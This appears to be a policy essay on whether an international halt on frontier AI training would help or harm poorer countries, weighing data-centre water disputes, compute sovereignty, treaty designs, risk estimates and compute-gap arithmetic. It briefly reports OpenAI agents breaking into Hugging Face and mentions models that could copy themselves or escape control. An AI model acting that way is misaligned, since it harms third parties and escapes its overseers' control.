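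The most famous claim about Cerrillos, Hao's statement that the data centre would use a thousand times as much fresh water as the community, is wrong. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, found that the correct figure was about 0.22 times the use of a city of 88,000 people, and Hao later corrected the error. The residents still had reason to worry, because Google originally planned to use 169 litres a second, or 14.6 million litres a day if the cooling ran constantly. That would have been a large demand on a region with a water deficit since 2010.

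In 2022, Uruguayan campaigners went to court to find out about Google's plans for a data center in Canelones, in southern Uruguay. They learned that its cooling system would take 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. The next year, Uruguay had its worst drought in 74 years. Protesters used the slogan "It's not drought, it's pillage", according to ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*. Google paused the project, made it smaller and switched to air cooling, and the government then approved it.

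Ana Filippini of the Movement for a Sustainable Uruguay called these changes important but said time pressure during the approval made the new plan hard to assess. *How AI boom is impacting Latin America, US* (Quaiser and Mergenthaler, 2025) reports experts' warnings that air cooling saves water but uses more electricity.

Both campaigns got real concessions from one of the world's richest companies, but neither stopped the industry. Chile had six data centre projects in 2017 and was expected to have 66 in 2026. In these accounts, neither campaign demanded an end to large-scale AI. Tania Rodríguez, founder of the Chilean water rights group Mosacat, came closest when she said Chile didn't need more data centres taking its water so that people in the North could "draw funny pictures on AI".

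### Why these critics may still reject a halt

Gebru has opposed a proposal much milder than a halt treaty, although she and Hao might be expected to welcome a treaty that would stop the development of larger models. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and three people who had written an earlier paper with her on the dangers of large language models rejected the letter in a statement that DAIR (2023) published.

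Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do. They agreed that technology executives shouldn't decide the future of AI alone, but they didn't want AI academics to decide it either. They wanted the people affected to have a say, such as traumatised content moderators and migrants who face automated border controls.

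Most of these objections appear to apply to the draft treaty too, though this is an inference. The treaty would leave existing models in use, so Google could still build a data centre in Cerrillos to answer users' requests, and a contractor in Nairobi could still pay its labellers as little as before. The treaty would also give permanent council seats to the United States and China, which Hao says poorer countries should stop imitating.

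Even the condition for ending a halt would trouble decolonial critics. More than 1,000 experts and public figures have called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hao would still object to a safe superintelligence if its builders had taken the data, land and water to make it.

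Supporters of a halt can answer that a treaty doesn't have to solve every problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't address wages in chemical factories, and few people fault it for that. A government that signs a halt treaty could also pass a labour law.

The critics' better argument is about political attention. In a randomised trial that ZNetwork describes, the research group Social Change Lab tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people. The argument about environmental harm did most to make people willing to act, and the one about extinction risk ranked last. The trial measured willingness rather than action, and the ZNetwork article encourages donors to fund campaigns against data centres. Still, the trial suggests that an organiser in Santiago would gain little by talking about superintelligence.

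Gebru also distrusts the people who give the warnings. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves, to escape liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture. That charge applies more to Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate their own pace than to a treaty that would forbid their next models.

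The danger has also become harder to call imaginary since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A system can be unreliable, as Gebru says, and dangerous for that reason. One can also distrust Altman and Amodei and still want their companies to stop. *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, shares Gebru's suspicion and dismisses the executives' calls for restraint as little more than "performative virtue signalling", but it also says that a slowdown would be desirable.

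### Refusal or compute sovereignty

Other writers start from the same facts but ask for more AI in the South. An essay published by E-International Relations (2025) condemns "AI colonialism" for its low wages, dangerous cobalt mines and data centres' heavy water use, much as Hao does. But its remedies include technology transfer, research funding and AI infrastructure for poorer countries. For supporters of compute sovereignty, the injustice is that others own what the South's work produces.

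In *In the Data Age, Digital Sovereignty is a Decolonization Project*, Cooke points out that Standard Bank, one of Africa's largest banks, and Eka Care, an Indian health app with over 110 million users, both run on Amazon's cloud. He praises Ethiopia's national digital identity system, which keeps its data under the country's control. He doesn't want the South to copy the big technology companies, and he admits that many governments lack the money and skills to replace them.

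If the United States gave Kenya 20,000 H100s, a supporter of compute sovereignty would welcome hardware that no foreign company could switch off, while someone who accepts Hao's argument would ask where the power was coming from. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that. The chips would therefore need about 28 megawatts, around 5% of the live data-centre capacity that Guy Zibi estimates for all of Africa.

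Decolonial critics should disagree about export controls too. Denying a country chips is colonial if the injustice is exclusion from the AI industry, but if the injustice is the industry itself, a country that can't buy 50,000 chips may have escaped a bad investment. Gebru hasn't defended export controls, but she said of the Chinese company DeepSeek that people innovate when they are constrained. She was still disappointed that it had built another large language model.

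Local ownership can keep profits in the country and protect users from a foreign cutoff, but it doesn't reduce the heat a data centre gives off. Global Voices describes a study of 25 years of NASA satellite data which found that a data centre owned by Uruguay's state telecommunications company, Antel, measurably warms its surroundings. Google's new centre, 11 kilometres away, will be five times larger.

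Pursuing "sovereignty" can also mean buying more from the companies the critics want to escape. According to 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, Michael Kratsios of the White House urged governments at the New Delhi summit to pursue "a sovereign AI capability". A country that follows this advice by buying American chips and cloud services may keep its data at home but remain just as dependent. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) expresses doubt that India's own language models and open cloud will do much about inequality within India.

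### Who can afford to refuse

Governments that want data centres can reply to Hao and Gebru that refusing AI is easier for people who already have its benefits. An American writer can turn down a chatbot and still live in a country with good hospitals, reliable electricity and most of the world's AI compute. Advising Malawi to be content with small tools could sound like advising it to skip factories because they pollute.

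Hao partly anticipates this reply. She sympathises with poor countries that offer data, minerals and labour in exchange for "a seat at the table", since colonialism is one reason they have so little else to offer. Brazil's government has chosen to compete for data centres and offers investors tax breaks. Its development minister, Márcio Elias Rosa, wants a clear policy to attract the centres, although he says it must take account of their demand for water and energy.

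Brazil also shows how the burden of that choice falls on local residents. In Eldorado do Sul, which a flood devastated in 2024, the company Scala plans an "AI City" with access to 1.8 gigawatts of power, at least three times Zibi's figure for all of Africa. The state government agreed to simplify the permits, and Scala doesn't have to hold public hearings or do a full environmental impact study. Most data centres need only a few dozen people to run them, so residents could get very little of the benefit even if the project helps Brazil's economy.

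The charge of privilege is also weaker against people who live next to the sites, such as Rodríguez, than against rich foreigners telling Chileans what they can do without. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the DAIR statement, reversed the charge in 2023, telling Reuters that ignoring AI's present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

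A community that refuses a data centre also loses less than the developmental reply implies. People in Cerrillos can still use a chatbot that runs in Virginia. A country takes a bigger risk if it gives up building large models, because it will have to rent them from abroad whenever a small tool won't do. A small tool may be enough to transcribe Māori or spot disease in cassava. But India's software companies compete with firms whose programmers use the best general models, so India would lose much more than Malawi by following Hao's advice.

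## The case that a halt protects poorer countries

Karen Hao's advice would leave India without large models of its own while American and Chinese companies went on building them. A halt treaty would stop those companies too. The treaty's supporters think poorer countries need this protection more than a chance to catch up, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill people not only in San Francisco but also in Lilongwe, where nobody is building one or has a vote on whether anyone should.

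Yudkowsky and Soares make this case, as does the campaign group PauseAI. Some researchers in India and Africa share much of their fear but generally ask for milder measures than a halt.

### The argument from shared risk

Supporters of a halt say that no country gains by building superintelligence, because it would kill its builders along with everyone else. They also say that companies trying to build it expose billions of people to that danger without their consent.

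The claim about gain holds only if disaster is very likely. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less admit this in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website. They imagine a leader who believes that AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They accept that some state might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they argue that the real odds are far worse and that AI development is "a race to suicide".

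For a poor country, even a bet with a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance that everyone dies looks bad, because the creator gets the gains while everybody shares the risk. At those odds, continuing is worthwhile for a country only if its potential gains are worth more than one-nineteenth of what it would lose if everyone died. Officials in Washington might believe that about an American superintelligence. Malawi would see gains that large only if an American company chose to share them or sold its services cheaply, so it can have good reason to want a halt at odds where the United States would rather race.

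Small island states took a similar position on climate change. They emit hardly any carbon, and they pushed for the Paris Agreement's stricter temperature goal because rising seas threatened them first.

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal published by the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), would turn the point about consent into a rule. States would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until developers had sufficient safety measures. A core group of states could begin, but the rule would eventually cover every country, so that none could impose unacceptable risks on the rest. The point about consent is also awkward for supporters of a halt, because nobody has asked Malawians whether they want one.

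Supporters add that a uniform limit restrains the leading AI companies first. Under the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, OpenAI would have to abandon its next large model, while a team in Kenya could go on training a detector for cassava disease. Most AI that poorer countries build today could also continue. But the treaty would also stop a company in Lagos or Bengaluru that wants to train a general-purpose model, before that company had earned anything from one.

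### What the treaty authors offer reluctant states

Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments to join a halt because their leaders fear for their own lives. They point out that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, hasn't used them, because its leaders know nobody wins a nuclear war.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the longer agreement of 2025, relies less on fear. In a post about countries that stay outside, the team observes that small states may hesitate because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure. The team wants wealthier members to share the costs and provide technical help. The United States and China would join early and pay for much of the groundwork. Members could also use the coalition's computing clusters, under supervision, for socially beneficial AI.

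Supervised access could help a country with almost no chips. A university in Malawi might get more computing power as a member than it could buy. But the clusters would be in other countries, and their owners would decide which uses were beneficial. The university would still depend on a foreign provider, as it does when it rents from Amazon, although a treaty could make the access harder to withdraw than a commercial account. The team describes this access as an inducement and doesn't say how much computing power each member would get.

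The coalition would ban imports of AI services from states that refused, restrict their access to raw materials for AI hardware, and deny them its chips. The team says sanctions and visa bans may also be necessary for countries that already have many advanced chips. It expects hardware in states outside the coalition to wear out and become obsolete. Without replacements, those states couldn't run the best existing models at a competitive cost, let alone train new ones.

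These penalties would fall on countries that don't intend to build superintelligence. The team argues that even a harmless outsider has to be watched, and that researchers from member states might move there to continue forbidden work. That is a fair worry about a country with many chips and engineers, but a poor reason to make a hospital in a small non-member state pay more to run a diagnostic model.

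### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty signed by every UN member state. It also asks individual countries to stop now rather than wait for the treaty, above all the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

Its proposal would forbid training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers could guarantee their safety. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three conditions:

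- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the numbers a model learns in training
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4

The compute limit is ten times the one in the draft treaty. A start-up with 1,700 H100s would have to train continuously for nearly six months to reach it. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would stay legal at any size.

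The condition about capability is much stricter than it was when PauseAI wrote it, because developers have since released many models that outperform GPT-4, including open-weight ones. A Nigerian company that trained a model as good as those anyone can now download would break the rule. PauseAI also wants an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. A model of that size can run on a phone, so the agency would review work by universities as well as by Google.

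PauseAI expects the limits to extend beyond the leaders over time, because it fears that better algorithms and chips could let someone train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and holding back advances in chips. The claim that a halt restrains only the leaders may be true for only the first few years.

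Two parts of PauseAI's proposal would help poorer countries more than MIRI's design does. PauseAI says that even a controllable superintelligence would be too powerful for one company or country, and that nobody should deploy it without strong democratic control. This partly answers critics who fear a "safe" system in American hands, though PauseAI doesn't say whether Indian voters would count as much as American ones. A treaty that needs every signature would also give small states bargaining power. Malawi could ask for guaranteed computing power in return for signing, whereas MIRI's coalition could go ahead without Malawi. But the same requirement would let any government hold up the treaty.

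### Southern arguments for restraint

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues give reasons based on conditions in poorer countries. Three of the five authors have worked with the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. The paper is about systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable tasks, which its authors thought might arrive within five to ten years.

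They expect such systems to do more damage where institutions are weak and armed conflict is common. Companies in rich countries could automate the office and factory work that they now send abroad, and poorer countries would lose the advantage of cheap labour. Governments could use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. They also cite a survey which found that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in richer countries do, and they think this could make manipulation easier.

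The last danger the paper describes is that an AI with the wrong goals could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. Abungu and colleagues argue that mass deaths in the South would be especially unjust if the technology that caused them came from the North and mainly benefited people there. They add that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in the traditions of many Southern communities. They share the critics' anger about who profits from AI, but that anger leads them to take extinction seriously, whereas Gebru and her co-authors dismissed talk of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary.

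They don't ask for a halt, however. They want Southern governments to appoint experts on the most capable systems, write policies for these dangers and form coalitions to press Western governments and companies. Most of the harms they describe could also happen without superintelligence, so a treaty that left today's models running would prevent only some of them.

In India, the main advocate is Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group. In January 2026, at the New Delhi launch of the report *India's AI Gambit* (2026), he asked the National Security Council to consider whether India could stop, control or regulate imports of models that might help make biological weapons, disrupt nuclear weapons, copy themselves or escape control. He also cited a new law in Angola that, by his account, makes big technology companies liable for threats to Angolan citizens.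 The chairman of India's National Security Advisory Board launched the report, and Pankaj Saran, a former deputy national security adviser, said there that today's choices on AI "will determine our existence as human race".

This support comes more from researchers and security officials than from governments' declared policies. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that India's AI summit in February gave priority to access and control over resources, unlike the earlier summits, which focused on safety. Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks* reports that at a separate safety meeting in New Delhi that month, India's former G20 negotiator Amitabh Kant argued that AI was no use unless farmers, women and students could use it. After the UN debates in September, Aguirre (2026) wrote in *Statement*, for the Future of Life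 Institute, that leaders had called for reining in the race to superintelligence. He welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building". Capacity-building usually means more AI for poorer countries, so those who asked for it do not necessarily support a halt.

### Markets and minerals as bargaining power

Waslekar's Strategic Foresight Group published a fuller plan in July 2026. *The Essential Convergence* (2026) proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would leave national laws in place and add common minimum safeguards. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the compact is meant to prevent both an irreversible loss of human control and AI that enables weapons of mass destruction.

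It has five parts, which Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes:

- an international accord defining unacceptable uses
- common standards for identifying and managing the risks
- an exchange for reporting incidents and near misses
- an insurance facility, whose insurers would demand safety measures before covering a dangerous system
- a "two-key" rule for the most dangerous scientific models, under which a developer could release one only with independent approval

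Waslekar suggested 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as the threshold for high-risk models, which is 100 to 1,000 times the draft treaty's cap. Models that crossed it would face scrutiny, not a ban. Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, called the plan "a rather light form of regulation" at the launch. He also said a shared sense of threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate.

The plan's most original idea is what the report calls demand-side governance, in which importing countries set conditions for any AI used in their markets. Most AI rules instead apply to developers, so they depend on the few countries where developers work. India, for example, could refuse to buy a model for its ministries until an independent laboratory had tested it, or require banks to insure against its failures. If Brazil and South Africa set the same conditions, a developer would have to meet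 them or lose all three markets. According to ICT4Peace, speakers at the launch said countries could also use minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep out dangerous models.

Poorer countries' leverage as markets looks fairly promising. ORF Middle East, a research institute, writes that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users are in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and neighbouring markets, although it calls their leverage "largely unrealised". Users bring in less money where few can pay for a subscription, but companies planning to grow still can't easily ignore India.

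Minerals provide less leverage. Africa supplies most of the world's tantalum, but Gallage observes in *Wealth without Agency*, a study of the Democratic Republic of Congo, that China overwhelmingly dominates the production and processing of critical minerals. A Congolese export ban might therefore hurt a Chinese refinery before it hurt Nvidia, and Congo would lose revenue immediately. The Ghanaian analyst Bright Simons doubts that Africa has minerals to spare. He calls its proven industrial reserves modest and estimates that if a few African economies used copper at the rate of middle-income Asian countries, they would need almost all the copper the continent now mines. The Netherlands has much more leverage because no other company makes the machines that ASML does.

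Both levers need countries to act together. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* criticizes Southern governments for excelling in rhetoric but avoiding collective action, and says the New Delhi summit's declaration fell far short of what the large developing markets needed. In *The Global Politics of AI*, Waslekar had hoped for a coalition that included India, Brazil, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Indonesia. These countries have very different relations with Washington and Beijing, and each could get a better deal on chips by acting alone.

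Abungu and colleagues doubt that a country can protect itself through domestic rules, because people can reach a blocked AI service through a virtual private network and the data centres running it may be abroad. India could still control what its ministries and banks buy, but no import rule would keep out an AI that had escaped its developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no one there had bought them. Demand-side rules can protect a country from catastrophe only if they change what developers do in their own countries.

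This may not be a fully independent Southern plan. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Existential Risks* (2026) shows that the group has run a joint process on extreme AI risks since January 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Having an American partner doesn't make the group's arguments wrong, and demand-side governance gives importing countries a role that most Northern proposals lack. ICT4Peace reports that African government representatives also supported the launch, but doesn't name their countries.

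A superintelligence ban would protect nobody if African and Latin American countries signed it but the United States and China, which lead in AI, did not. The treaty banning nuclear weapons for all countries has a similar gap. In 2017, 122 states, most of them in the Global South, voted for it, and it came into force in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

### Force against states that stay out

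Even if the danger is real, a treaty could let powerful states coerce weak ones. Yudkowsky and Soares write that members may have to use military force against a state determined to continue, and that saving humanity would justify even a war if that state chose to escalate. Their example of a coalition that could deter such a state is the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain, none of which is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

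They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The MIRI team also uses Iran as an example and writes that it is trying to build nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found it in breach of its obligations, so the suspicion had some basis. But a government in the South could reasonably conclude that a powerful state may attack on evidence its own analysts consider inconclusive.

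The MIRI team's plan, like the draft treaty, would start with sanctions and use force only as a last resort, and it asks members to limit harm to bystanders. A treaty could further reduce the danger of abuse by requiring independent inspectors to confirm a forbidden training run before anyone used force. That would take time, and a state close to building superintelligence might use the delay to finish. Denying chips to a country that refuses inspection is easier to defend than bombing it, because members can resume sales if they turn out to be wrong.

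### How the size of the danger changes the answer

Estimates of the danger differ enormously and cover different periods. The table converts three of them to ten-year risks by spreading each evenly over its period, then multiplies each risk by Kenya's population of about 56 million.

| Estimate of human extinction from AI | Risk over ten years | Expected deaths in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament: about 3% this century | 0.4% | 220,000 |
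| Geoffrey Hinton: 10% to 20% within 30 years | 3% to 7% | 1.9 to 3.7 million |
| Evan Hubinger: more than 10% within a decade | More than 10% | More than 5.6 million |

The tournament figure comes from IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* gives the estimate by Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made today's AI possible. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. All three are judgements, because there are no past extinctions from which to calculate a rate. The real risk also probably varies from year to year, and a ten-year halt would remove it only if researchers used the time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and would otherwise just postpone it.

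A reader who accepts the lowest estimate could reasonably oppose a halt. An expected 220,000 deaths is still a serious loss, and the figure leaves out the future generations that Abungu and colleagues care about. But better medicine and farming might save more Kenyans than that over the same ten years. At this level of risk, testing, incident reports and purchasing rules would make more sense than a halt, and bombing a data centre would be very hard to justify.

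If Hinton's or Hubinger's estimate of the risk is right, Kenya has a strong interest in stopping the leading companies. IDM reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But someone who accepts either estimate still thinks AI will most likely not kill everyone, in which case a halt would have made Kenya give something up for nothing. Kenya would therefore do well to support a treaty but bargain hard over it, for instance by demanding a guaranteed amount of computing power and a fixed date for review. Persuasion alone is also least likely to bring in every state at this level of risk, because the odds are close to those at which Yudkowsky and Soares expect some government to gamble.

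The Strategic Foresight Group tries to avoid choosing a number. In its report, the group asks whether people should tolerate "any risk that threatens the survival of civilization", and whether developers can confidently show that dangerous behaviour in their systems would die out before it spread. This puts the burden of proof on the companies instead of on Kenya. Taken literally, the test would forbid building a superintelligence, since no company can yet meet it for one. That is a much stricter policy than the group recommends.

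If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, even an unfair treaty would be better than none. Kenya could still demand compensation and a larger vote, but it would be foolish to refuse to sign without them. Using force against a state that was really building superintelligence would also be defensible. But a government that is certain superintelligence is deadly could still be wrong about what is happening inside a particular data centre in another country.

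## Whether a limit preserves the gap or narrows it

Critics of a halt treaty say it would lock in the American lead, and supporters say it would hold the leaders back while other countries catch up. Either can be right, depending on how high the limit is and who can still buy chips. For many poorer countries, it also depends on whether chips were what they lacked.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A leading company trains its largest model with 5×10^26 FLOP and increases that amount fivefold each year. A follower starts with a hundredth as much, 5×10^24 FLOP, and increases it threefold each year.

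With no limit, the leader's advantage after t years is 100 × (5/3)^t, or about 460 after three years. By then the follower is using 27 times as much compute as it began with but has fallen further behind.

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 5×10^26 FLOP, the leader's current level. The follower keeps tripling its training compute each year and reaches the cap when 3^t = 100, after about 4.2 years.

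A cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the draft halt treaty, works differently because both companies are already above it. Neither may repeat its last training run. Their new models would be equal in compute, but the leader could keep selling an old model trained with 100 times as much compute as the follower's best.

If the follower can't buy more chips, it can't grow, and the leader keeps its 100 to 1 advantage even under a cap. Export controls without a cap are worse for the follower, because the leader keeps growing.

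| Rule | Leader's largest new run after three years (FLOP) | Follower's | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.3×10^28 | 1.4×10^26 | About 460 to 1 |
| Cap at 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | About 4 to 1, and none after 4.2 years |
| Cap at 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | None in new models, 100 to 1 in old ones |
| Cap at 5×10^26, no chips for the follower | 5×10^26 | 5×10^24 | 100 to 1 |
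| No cap, no chips for the follower | 6.3×10^28 | 5×10^24 | 12,500 to 1 |

The starting figures are close to real ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 5.8×10^24. Grok 4 may be unusual, though. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month later and used only about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. A follower that far behind would reach a cap at GPT-5's level in a little over two years.

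The growth rates are less certain. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In data up to January 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 2.9 times a year for leading Chinese language models and 4.8 times for models from elsewhere. Another reasonable fit to the same data gives 3.5 and 4.3, and at those rates an advantage of 100 would grow to about 185 in three years, well short of 460.

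The gap might shrink even without a treaty. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips, but Epoch AI says that within a few years their growth may depend much more directly on how fast factories can make new ones. If the leader in the example slowed to 2.5 times a year while the follower kept tripling, the ratio would fall to 58 in three years. The follower might slow down too, since it would be buying from the same factories. Still, critics and supporters of a halt both tend to assume that the leaders will otherwise keep widening their lead, and that isn't certain.

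### What the example leaves out

The example compares training compute, but a country can use a model without having trained it. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, a university in Accra gets the trained model without needing the chips to train it. The rows in the table therefore overstate how far behind a user would be.

They also ignore the chips that companies already own. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days and reach the draft treaty's cap in under half an hour. A company under a training cap would use a machine like that to run existing models for more customers, or to let them work longer on each question. A follower with few chips would remain behind in these uses even after its models had caught up. But chips no longer needed for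 training might become cheaper to rent, which would help start-ups in poorer countries.

Renting also makes denying chips less effective. A company that can't import H100s may be able to rent them in another country's data centre, as some Chinese firms do. The ratio in the example would stay at 100 only if the rule covered rental as well as sales.

The largest omission is algorithmic progress. If only compute mattered, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would be nearly three years behind, because a leader whose compute grows fivefold a year takes that long to increase it a hundredfold. Real followers are much closer. Kimi K2.5 roughly equalled Grok 4 six and a half months later, with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. It scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and Grok 4 scored 147, a difference well within the margin of error.

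Better methods explain some of that, but it is hard to tell how much from these two models, because Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Companies that are behind also learn from those ahead. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training of models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what worked. A competitor that can see what worked may skip many of those experiments, or train its model on the outputs of a better one, which is called distillation.

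A cap at the leader's level could therefore close the gap in months rather than 4.2 years. But a cap at 10^24 FLOP would stop even the efficient followers. Training Kimi K2.5 took almost six times that much compute. To match it under the cap, a company would need methods almost six times as efficient, and the draft treaty restricts research into such methods.

### How far open-weight models trail

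Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

Other measurements give a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that some private testers ran Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may have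 lowered the scores. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give about eight months, close to CAISI's estimate.

The lag is therefore probably between four and eight months. If a halt began today, a school in Nairobi that relies on open-weight models would stay that far behind the customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. Without a halt, it would probably be just as far behind, but its models would keep improving. For users, then, a halt mainly takes away future improvement and has little effect on their relative position. The critics' point about a frozen hierarchy applies better to companies and governments that want to build models themselves.

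This reassurance depends on companies continuing to publish weights. *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion article from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), says Chinese firms have begun to withhold their best systems. If most of them did so, the gap for everyone else would widen even without a treaty.

The best open-weight models are also expensive to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000. A hospital in Lilongwe would more likely rent access to Kimi K3 than run it, so a foreign company could still cut the hospital off.

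### Chinese progress under chip controls

China is the best test of how chip restrictions affect a follower, since the US has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap hasn't widened in the way the bottom row of the table would suggest.

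Kimi K3 made the controls look weaker still. Days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Early assessments put the model, from the roughly 300-employee company Moonshot, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, among others, hadn't expected a Chinese model that close for at least another six months. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

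Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the belief that China was six to eight months behind the U.S., according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. One launch is weak evidence for that claim. Epoch's October figure, published after Kimi K3's launch, put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. A country that catches up with July's second-best model can also be behind again by September.

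It is also hard to tell how much the controls have held China back, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Epoch's fitted trend for Chinese training compute changes in October 2021, a year before the first controls, so something else must have contributed, probably limited funds. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, blamed the shortage of compute at Chinese laboratories on both the export controls and a lack of capital. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, spent together. Those two couldn't have afforded to match Anthropic's spending even with free trade in chips.

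The controls seem to restrict how many people can use Chinese models more than the models' quality. Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions because it ran out of computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a Mexican university's summary of South China Morning Post reporting. China still can't make the most advanced chips because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines of its own. In eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, warns that enthusiasm for Chinese open models can give a misleading picture of the race.

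Export controls on China may have benefited some third countries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how China, partly constrained by the controls, has organised its AI industry around open models and rapid deployment. If the controls pushed Chinese companies towards open models, they helped produce the free models that poorer countries now use. Malaysia, for example, built its national AI programme on DeepSeek's model, according to SAIIA.

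China's record is weak evidence of how Kenya would do under similar restrictions. China has its own chip industry, a huge home market and several times as much compute as all of Africa. Kenya has none of those advantages, but the US has not denied chips to Kenya the way it has to China.

### What holds AI back in poorer countries

The example assumed that the follower already trains large models. A country that trains none can't triple its training runs, however many chips it is allowed to import. Most African countries are in that position, and they face obstacles well before export licences become relevant.

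In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria in Kenya's Rift Valley, a deal the Biden administration had helped arrange. The centre would run on geothermal power and offer cloud services to governments and businesses. It had not been built by September 2026, according to iAfrica's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

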